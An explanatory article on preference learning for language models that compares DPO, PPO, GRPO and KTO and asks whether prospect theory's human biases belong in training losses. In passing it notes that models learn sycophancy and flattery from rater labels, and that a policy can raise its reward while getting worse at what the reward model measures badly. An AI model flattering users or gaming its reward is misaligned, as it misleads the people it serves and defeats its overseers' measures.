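# Whether human biases should be built into the post-training of language models

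## Preference learning, inductive bias and prospect theory

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. They then post-train it using demonstrations, judgments of its outputs by people or machines, or automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right. Both stages adjust the model to lower a loss, a formula that measures how far the model is from the target set by the training data. Researchers disagree over whether the post-training loss should copy the ways people misjudge value and probability. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that the losses that work best already contain some of these distortions. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) deliberately add more of them in *Humanline*, and say this makes training faster and cheaper and lets it use data from any source. Some other researchers attribute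 such gains to ordinary features of optimization, some think training should correct for human errors, and others expect strong assumptions about people to stop helping once data are plentiful.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their comparisons, ratings or approvals, and training a model on the result. Much of what developers want from a model can't be checked against a correct answer. For example, nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation, but most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this as a core intuition for why preference data work so well.

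In a typical interface, a rater sees two answers to one prompt and marks a preference on a scale. The scale may have five points with a tie in the middle, or eight points and no tie, as in Anthropic's early work. Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won, though both answers may be wrong. Many applications also collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, and Ethayarajh and colleagues' KTO method needs only labels of that kind. Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract with a data vendor at about 500,000 dollars, which is one reason many teams use another model to judge answers.

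To turn comparisons into scores, most methods rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred output, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward, a single number that stands for how good an output is. Then

$$\Pr(\text{a rater picks } y_w \text{ over } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

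In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between their rewards. A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. This makes it a feedback model, an assumption about how people's true preferences produce their judgments. Under this assumption, raters disagree or make mistakes more often the closer two outputs are in quality.

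Nobody observes $r$ directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. The reward model then stands in for the raters. Developers adjust the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, so that its outputs score well, while a penalty holds it close to a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. The policy should maximize

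$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the outputs that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log-ratio $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over those same outputs. Without the penalty, the policy can gain reward while getting worse at things that the reward model measures badly, such as producing grammatical text. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

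This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two outputs that the reference model produces equally often and whose rewards differ by 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy produces the better output 2.7 times as often as the worse one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often.

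### The DPO, PPO and GRPO objectives

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Lambert goes through the derivation in full, and its main step is short. Solving the equation above for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and since $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs, it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

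$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each logarithm is the log-ratio of one output. Researchers also call it the implied reward because it replaces the reward model's score. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the log-ratios become 0.69 and −0.69, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. A pair has more weight in the update when the rejected output has the higher implied reward. A known weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so it can fall while *both* outputs become less likely,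 as long as the rejected output's log-ratio falls faster. The freed probability may then go to outputs that are not in the data.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps an explicit reward and works token by token. For each token $y_t$ it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

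The policy that generated the data is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so $\rho_t$ measures how much more likely the token has become since then. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the token turned out than the average of what the policy might have produced at that point. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer endpoint.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. For a good token, with an advantage of 1, the objective rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2 and then goes flat, so training stops pushing the ratio up. For a bad token, with an advantage of −1, the objective rises as the ratio falls to 0.8 and is flat below that. If a good token's ratio has fallen to 0.5, training still pushes it back up at full strength, so the mistake can be corrected. Lambert gives the usual reason for clipping, which is that without a limit a single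 batch of data can change the policy so much that it breaks. Clipping became part of the debate about human biases because Liu and colleagues derive it from how people perceive probability.

PPO needs an additional network to estimate the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets rid of that network by drawing $G$ outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with each other. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, token $t$ of output $i$ contributes

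$$\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0), \quad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of output $i$. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each output and then over the $G$ outputs in the group, and training increases that average. If four attempts at a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong attempt about −0.6, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The final term penalizes distance from $\pi_0$, a fixed model such as the initial one. According to Lambert, many developers who train models to reason now switch this term off. Some papers call $\pi_0$ the reference model, but Liu and colleagues use that name for $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the copy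 that sets the ratio, and call $\pi_0$ the baseline.

### Online and offline training

In online training, the policy repeatedly generates new outputs and is updated using labels from a reward model, a checker or a person. Offline training uses a fixed set of outputs from elsewhere, such as human writing or the answers of other models. Developers usually run PPO and GRPO online, and DPO and KTO offline.

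The loss and the source of the data are separate choices, though. Running DPO on fresh samples closes much of its gap with standard PPO, but not all of it, and PPO run on frozen data performs about as well as offline DPO. These results suggest that a good part of the difference between the two families comes from the source of the data and only some of it from the loss.

Online training tends to produce better results than offline training, but it uses more compute, takes longer and is less stable. In Liu and colleagues' tests on following instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained online had win rates against a frontier model 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the same model trained offline. The cause of this gap is less clear, but Lambert mentions two possibilities. Offline data consist of text written by previous or other models, so the training signal concerns outputs that the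 policy might never produce, and DPO can lower the probability of both outputs in a pair. Yet the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took both answers in each pair from outside models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers, on the theory that the contrast between two outputs matters more than which model wrote them. The extent to which training needs the policy's own outputs is therefore unsettled, even before human perception is considered.

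The related term "on-policy" can be misleading because it has two meanings. In reinforcement learning, it describes data from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert explains that people who collect preference data use it more loosely, for outputs from the same family of models.

### Bias and flexibility

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others independently of the data. In post-training it comes mainly from the shape of the loss. For example, five people rate each of two answers from 1 to 5. The first answer gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the second gets 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. A learner that gives each answer a single score and minimizes squared error will settle on the mean and rank the second answer higher, by 4.4 to 4.2. A learner that minimizes absolute error will settle on the median and rank the first answer higher, by 5 to 4. A thousand more ratings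 in the same proportions would not remove the disagreement, because the loss determines what each learner estimates. Some other inductive biases, such as a starting guess, do fade as data accumulate.

Human bias, by contrast, is a systematic departure of people's judgment from expected-value reasoning, such as weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Raters also have other failings, which enter the model through their labels. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, flattery, and answers with the right opening words. Developers who write loss aversion into a loss function do so deliberately, whereas the model learns sycophancy from the data without anyone having to choose it.

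Statisticians use "bias" in yet another sense, calling an estimator biased if its average over many samples differs from the true quantity. REINFORCE Leave One Out, a close relative of GRPO, compares each output's reward with the average reward of the *other* outputs for the same prompt. Leaving out the output's own reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. An unbiased estimator is not necessarily better, since one with some bias may vary less from sample to sample, and the argument about plentiful data depends on that trade-off.

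So a loss-averse loss function is an inductive bias modelled on a human bias, and it may or may not introduce statistical bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the best loss function depends on which inductive biases suit a given setting, and someone with no interest in psychology can agree. It is much harder to show that the human biases are the suitable ones.

"Flexible" causes similar trouble. It can refer to model flexibility, the range of human preferences a method can represent. Bradley-Terry is quite rigid in this sense. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of single scores can reproduce the pattern. If half the raters strongly want short answers and half strongly want long ones, the fitted gap between the two is 0, the same as if nobody had a preference. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, reviews the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out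 in the 1940s for representing a person's preferences with one number, and concludes that essentially none of them holds for this sort of data. Preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and mix helpfulness, tone, length and taste.

Liu and colleagues promise more flexible training in a different sense. They mean data-source flexibility, meaning how freely a method can use outputs that the current model did not generate. A method can have one kind of flexibility without the other. DPO, for example, accepts pairs from any model, even if it does better with some than with others, but it still has every restriction of Bradley-Terry. Writing a fixed account of human perception into a loss might widen the choice of data while narrowing the range of people the method fits.

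### Prospect theory

Expected-value reasoning multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Expected utility theory, for decades the standard account of choice under risk, replaces the outcomes with utilities and keeps the probabilities unchanged. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. That version transformed each probability separately, so it could predict that a person would choose a gamble plainly worse than another on offer. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) fixed this problem with a cumulative version, which the work on language models draws on.

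The theory has two parts. The value function turns an outcome $z$ into felt value. It works on the difference $d = z - z_0$, where $z_0$ is a reference point, often the status quo:

$$v = d^{\,\alpha} \ \text{ for a gain } (d \ge 0), \qquad v = -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} \ \text{ for a loss } (d < 0)$$

The exponent $\alpha$ produces diminishing sensitivity. At the 1992 median estimate of 0.88, winning 200 dollars feels 1.84 times as good as winning 100. The coefficient $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. Its median estimate is 2.25, so losing 100 dollars hurts 2.25 times as much as winning 100 dollars pleases.

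The weighting function replaces objective probabilities with perceived ones:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If $\gamma$ were 1, the function would leave probabilities unchanged. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which make the curve an inverted S, steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between. The function applies to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a gain is $w$ of the probability of doing at least that well, minus $w$ of the probability of doing strictly better. The weight of a loss is calculated the same way, using the probabilities of doing at least that badly and of doing strictly worse.

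Liu and colleagues use a gamble with a 60 percent chance of winning 50 dollars, a 20 percent chance of winning 100, and a 20 percent chance of losing 100. The 100-dollar prize gets a weight of $w(0.2)$, which is 0.261. The chance of winning at least 50 dollars is 0.8, and $w(0.8)$ is 0.607, so the 50-dollar prize gets a weight of 0.607 − 0.261, or about 0.35. The weighting function has a separate constant for losses, which gives the loss a weight of about 0.26 as well.

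| Outcome (dollars) | Probability | Weight | Felt value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 31.3 | 10.84 |
| +100 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 57.5 | 15.01 |
| −100 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −129.5 | −33.28 |

The products add up to −7.43, so a person with the median parameters rejects the gamble, although its expected value is a gain of 30 dollars. The rejection requires both distortions. The total is +4.4 with the true probabilities and the same value function, and +11.1 with the distorted weights and no loss aversion. Liu and colleagues illustrate the weighting with round numbers that give the prizes weights of 0.5 and 0.3, which makes the increase in the rare prize's weight look like the main effect. With the measured constant, the larger change is in the ordinary prize, which loses over 40 percent of its weight.

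### How well the estimates have held up

Prospect theory's best-known parameter estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each was paid a flat 25 dollars for three one-hour sessions, in which they repeatedly chose between a gamble and various sure amounts. In a separate set of problems, Tversky and Kahneman asked how large a gain would offset an equal chance of a given loss. The median answer was 202 dollars for a loss of 100 and 61 dollars for a loss of 25.

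Later work supports loss aversion but puts the coefficient somewhat below the classic 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, analyzed 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual estimates vary considerably. The working version of the study, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reported a median of only 1.69, which is lower than the mean because a tail of very high estimates pulls the mean up. Still, 93.9 percent of the estimates were above 1, the point at which losses and gains weigh the same.

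Narrower reviews gave even lower estimates of loss aversion. According to Brown and colleagues, Neumann and Böckenholt estimated it in 2014 at 1.49 from studies of how consumers choose brands, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies, and found less loss aversion in unpublished than in published work. In 2018, Walasek and colleagues refitted the raw data from 17 articles on gambles with one model and got 1.31.

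These differences are large enough to change decisions. The gamble in the table breaks even at a coefficient of about 1.75, so a person at the 2024 mean would refuse it and a person at the 2021 median would take it. The finding that losses weigh more than gains looks secure for choices about money, but anyone who wants to build the human degree of loss aversion into a loss function has to choose from a wide range of estimates.

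The 25 students in the 1992 study weighted probabilities in very similar ways. All of them gave an even chance a weight below one half, for both gains and losses. Twenty-two showed the full pattern that the theory predicts, taking risks for unlikely gains and likely losses and avoiding them for likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman report that paying people according to their choices does not eliminate the main departures from expected utility. Economists have since estimated the theory's parameters in many countries.

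The curve's exact form is less certain than its general shape, and other researchers have proposed different formulas for it. Tversky and Kahneman recommend theirs for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and warn that nearer the ends people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. The rarest and most extreme outcomes lie at the ends of the curve, and a language model can produce an enormous number of rare outputs. Liu and colleagues consider it intractable to infer the probabilities that people perceive over so many possible outputs, so they assume that the curve has the same shape for text as for money.

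## A human value function in the loss

Prospect theory had little influence on machine learning before 2024, and most of that influence was in human-robot interaction. Ethayarajh and colleagues brought it into post-training with a paper posted in February 2024 and published that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used the theory's value function but not its weighting function. They claim that DPO and PPO already contain a value function of sorts, and that a loss built around a more human one can match or beat DPO with simpler labels.

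### Human-aware losses

To apply the value function to text, Ethayarajh and colleagues need an amount, a reference point and a curve. The amount is the log-ratio of an output, $r_\theta(x,y)$, which a loss may also multiply by a fixed factor. The reference point is the average log-ratio of some comparison outputs $y'$, drawn from a distribution $Q$ that differs from loss to loss. The curve $v$ turns the difference into value. A human-aware loss, or HALO, is any loss of the form

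$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[\,r_\theta(x,y')\,]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $a_{x,y}$ encodes the feedback and is negative for a good output, so lowering the loss raises the output's value. The constant $C$ depends only on the dataset. The curve must never fall as the difference rises, and neither the curve nor $a_{x,y}$ may depend on the policy or the reference model.

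DPO fits this form with the rejected output as the only comparison. Its loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the gap between the two implied rewards, so the curve is $\log\sigma$ and the reference point is the implied reward of the rejected output. This curve is loss averse, since a gain of 2 from the reference point adds 0.57 to the value and a loss of 2 takes away 1.43, about 2.5 times as much. But each further step into the losses lowers the value by more than the last, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that human sensitivity diminishes in both directions.

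PPO-Clip, the clipped form of PPO, fits the definition token by token. The proof covers a single update and treats the sampled text and its advantages as fixed. Let $z$ be the logarithm of a token's probability ratio, so that $z = 0$ means no change from the old policy. A token with a positive advantage contributes that advantage times the smaller of $e^z$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which rises with $z$ and then goes flat. A token with a negative advantage contributes the size of that advantage times the larger of $e^z$ and $1-\varepsilon$, with a minus sign that can go into $a_{x,y}$.

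If the policy and the reference model are the same model, every log-ratio is 0, so a HALO has the same value whichever model that is. For DPO, this value is 0.693, the loss at the start of training. A loss whose value varies with the model in this case is therefore not a HALO. Conditional fine-tuning and SLiC are two examples. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each output and trains the model with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text. Users later supply the "good" marker. SLiC, a method from 2023, pushes the log-probability of the preferred output above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin and adds a cross-entropy term. Both losses use the policy's own probabilities without dividing them by a reference model's, so their values change from one model to the next.

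The requirements for belonging to the family are fairly loose. A curve doesn't have to be loss averse, and PPO-Clip qualifies even though its curve for a good token bends upward between the reference point and the clip, whereas the human curve for gains bends downward. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore claim only that membership explains part of the advantage of losses such as DPO over plain cross-entropy.

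### From the power function to KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is the paper's own HALO. It starts from the 1992 value function and replaces the power curve with the logistic function $\sigma$. The power curve is awkward to train on because, with an exponent of 0.88, its slope grows without limit near the reference point, and every output is exactly at that point when training starts. The logistic function has a moderate slope there and keeps the general shape of the human curve, bending downward for gains and upward for losses.

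Far from the reference point, KTO's logistic curve flattens much more than the power curve estimated for people in 1992. The power curve has a slope of 0.88 at a distance of 1 from the reference point and still has a slope of 0.55 at a distance of 50. A constant $\beta$, usually 0.1, sets how fast the logistic curve flattens. At that setting, the curve's slope at a distance of 50 is under 3 percent of its slope at the reference point. Much of KTO's behaviour with bad data depends on replacing the power curve with the logistic one.

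The reference point also changes. DPO compares an output with one rejected alternative, but KTO assumes that people judge it against everything the policy might have written. The natural reference point is then the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs, which is the KL divergence:

$$z_0 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big)$$

Good and bad outputs then get separate multipliers, $\lambda_D$ for desirable ones and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones:

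$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

The term $\lambda_y$ is the multiplier that applies to the output, and it only keeps the loss from going negative. Lowering the loss means raising the log-ratios of good outputs above $z_0$ and pushing those of bad outputs below it. Labels on single outputs are enough because the formula doesn't require pairs. Ratings also work if the developer picks a threshold between good and bad.

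The multipliers are KTO's version of the loss-aversion coefficient, though they work a little differently. In prospect theory the coefficient applies to any outcome below the reference point. In KTO it depends on the label, so a good output gets $\lambda_D$ even while its log-ratio lies below $z_0$. The two schemes coincide only if training ends with every good output above the reference point and every bad one below it. Both multipliers are 1 by default. Since the logistic curve is symmetric, KTO as shipped has no loss aversion at all, whereas DPO, which nobody designed with psychology in mind, has quite a lot. (Trials with unequal multipliers belong to the later question of whether resemblance to people explains the gains.)

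Computing $z_0$ exactly would require fresh samples from the policy for each prompt, which is slow, so KTO estimates it from a small batch of prompts and their outputs. It shifts the outputs by one place, so that the first prompt goes with the second output, the second prompt with the third, and the last prompt with the first. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with 0. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 0.4, −0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, all four examples in the batch get a reference point of 0.3.

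The mismatch is deliberate, because people often chose the matched outputs as clear examples of good or bad answers, which makes their log-ratios unusually large in one direction or the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting estimate is statistically biased. They add that a person's reference point would also be biased, since nobody perceives the full range of what a model might write, and people give too much weight to the outputs they have judged recently. This argument is a rather loose defence of the shortcut, because nothing shows that the two biases are in the same direction.

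The reference point, $z_0$, is meant to discourage crude changes. Suppose the policy raises the probability of a good answer by favouring its opening phrase everywhere. The log-ratios of unrelated answers with the same opening rise too, $z_0$ rises with them, and the value of the good answer hardly improves. To increase that value substantially, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answer from the others. Each training step treats the estimate of $z_0$ as a fixed number that only determines where each output falls on the curve, so training doesn't directly adjust the policy to lower it. If the policy has already been fine-tuned on the same good answers, the estimate soon approaches 0, and developers can set it to 0 to avoid computing it.

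### Which examples KTO ignores

How strongly an example affects the policy depends on the slope of the curve at that example. In KTO, a good output pushes its own log-ratio up, and a bad output pushes its own down, with a weight of

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big), \qquad s = \beta\,(r_\theta - z_0)$$

In DPO, training on a pair raises its margin $m$ with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the log-ratio of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one. The table gives both weights for $\beta = 0.1$, a KTO reference point of 1 and multipliers of 1.

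| Log-ratio of a good output (KTO) or margin of a pair (DPO) | Weight in KTO | Weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.0006 | 0.0993 |
| −10 | 0.0187 | 0.0731 |
| 0 | 0.0249 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0378 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

KTO and DPO both give little weight to examples that the policy has already learned, but they differ on examples that it gets badly wrong. KTO gives a good output with a log-ratio of −50 about a fortieth of the weight of one at 5, so that output has little effect on training. DPO gives a pair with a margin of −50 almost the largest weight it can. Such values can easily arise because log-ratios add up over tokens. If the policy makes each token of a 500-token answer about 10 percent less likely than the reference model does, the log-ratio is already about −50.

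Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, in general, as an output's log-ratio goes to plus or minus infinity, its contribution to the KTO gradient goes to zero, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They suggest this could be an advantage because real feedback is noisy, and when an answer labeled "good" has become extremely unlikely under the policy, the label may be wrong. DPO would still make large updates to fit it.

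But an answer can also be hard to learn because it is unusual and right, and KTO will still give it little weight. The symmetrical case, in which the policy has come to favour a bad output very strongly, looks more worrying. At a log-ratio of 50, the "bad" label has a weight of only 0.0007, although this is where a developer who wants to remove an entrenched bad habit needs the correction. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underfitting and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 does help, since the good output at −50 then gets 94 percent of the weight of the one at 5, but it also removes most of the protection against wrong labels.

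There is an explanation for this tolerance of errors that needs no psychology. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, treat learning from pairs as a classification problem. They call a loss $\ell$ symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals the same constant $K$. The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-z)$, is symmetric, and DPO's $-\log\sigma(z)$ is not. If annotators flip a share $e$ of the labels at random, the expected loss becomes

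$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

When one label in five is wrong, the expected loss is $0.6\,\ell(z) + 0.2K$, so the errors weaken the training signal but leave solutions ranked in the same order as under the clean loss. The result extends to one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality, because swapping the order of the two answers in a pair also swaps the label. Nishimori and colleagues also prove that the policy will be better than the reference model if its implied reward merely ranks outputs correctly.

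Their proofs cover pairs, not KTO, but the same algebra works for KTO if the multipliers are equal and the reference point is fixed, because an output's loss is $1-\sigma(s)$ under one label and $\sigma(s)$ under the other, which add up to 1. If annotators label good answers as bad more often than they label bad answers as good, the effect in KTO is the same as changing the two multipliers.

### When people disagree

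Labels can conflict without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40 percent prefer B to A. The reference model produces A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. For a majority share of $p$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} = 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$$

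So the trained policy produces B, which most people like less, more than three times as often as A. The implied reward does rank A higher, but the majority is too small to overcome the head start that the reference model gives B. For the same data and equal multipliers of $\lambda$, the KTO loss comes to

$$\lambda\,\big[\,1 - (2p-1)\,\big(\sigma(u_A) - \sigma(u_B)\big)\big], \qquad u = \beta\,(r_\theta - z_0)$$

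Lowering the loss always means making A more likely and B less likely, however small the majority that prefers A and whichever output the reference model is more likely to produce. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the best KTO policy produces only A.

How much this matters in practice depends on $\beta$. At the usual 0.1, the majority's factor of 1.5 is raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58, and DPO produces A more than 11 times as often as B. DPO would still favour B, the minority's answer, if the reference model favoured it by more than 58 to 1, which is not unusual for two answers of a few hundred tokens each.

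It is also debatable whether DPO's behaviour is a fault. Its objective penalises moving away from the reference model, and a narrow majority is a weak reason to do so. KTO lets 51 percent of raters decide the outcome entirely. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this way of settling disagreements conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that the people who label public datasets don't represent the wider population.

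The theorem behind KTO's most attractive property under disagreement also requires equal multipliers, so the property depends on leaving out loss aversion, the best-known human bias. If $\lambda_U$ were 2.25 times $\lambda_D$, the ratio Tversky and Kahneman estimated for humans, the 40 percent who marked A down would outweigh the 60 percent who marked it up, and training would push both answers down.

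A further theorem shows that different rewards can produce the same preferences and the same best policy but different felt values. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, adding 3 to both leaves the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the first at 0.73, because the gap is the same. The best policy stays the same too. But with $\beta$ at 1 and a reference point fixed at 0, the felt values rise from 0.73 and 0.50 to 0.98 and 0.95. A person would be indifferent to the second answer before the change and happy with either answer after it. Comparisons would be the same in both cases, so a method that fits them perfectly may not maximize what people feel. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4, but none of their experiments isolates this effect.

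### Experiments with KTO

In the widest comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models from two open families, Pythia and Llama, with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used the same preference data for KTO and DPO, but for KTO they split each pair and labelled the preferred answer good and the rejected one bad. They call this assumption naive because both answers may be good. They ran each method with and without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model first learns to imitate example answers. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those example answers.

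After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at all sizes. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference, which Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret to mean that a model needs a minimum capacity before the choice between KTO and DPO matters. For the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, KTO without SFT was competitive with SFT followed by KTO, which was not true of any other method they tested. Models trained with DPO but without SFT gave much longer answers and tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

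All methods used DPO's default learning rate, which sets the size of each update. KTO works best with a rate 2 to 10 times higher because its log-ratios tend to be smaller. If anything, this comparison therefore understates KTO's performance.

The most quoted numbers come from a smaller experiment. Ethayarajh and colleagues took Zephyr, a model that had already gone through SFT, and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, a preference dataset rated by GPT-4, not people. They changed one part of KTO at a time and tested the results on four benchmarks. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests difficult reasoning, TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2 measures the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to a baseline model's.

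| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, risk-neutral value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

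KTO's large gains over DPO are concentrated in mathematics and reasoning, where it leads by 13.5 and 8.5 points. The mathematics gap is well beyond chance, because GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The two methods are within a point of each other on general knowledge and programming, and KTO lowers the model's TydiQA score by 5 points from its level before training.

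KTO might have benefited indirectly from paired data, since its training set still had a good and a bad output for each prompt. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly kept only one output per prompt, which halved the data and left no pairs to compare. KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K, compared with 40.0 for DPO.

In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded growing shares of the good examples before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With 90 percent of them gone, there were ten bad examples for each good one, and KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs. This result is useful to anyone whose users complain far more often than they praise. The multipliers had to make up for the imbalance, so the researchers set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_U$ to 1, in line with their recommendation that the good examples get between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the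 bad ones.

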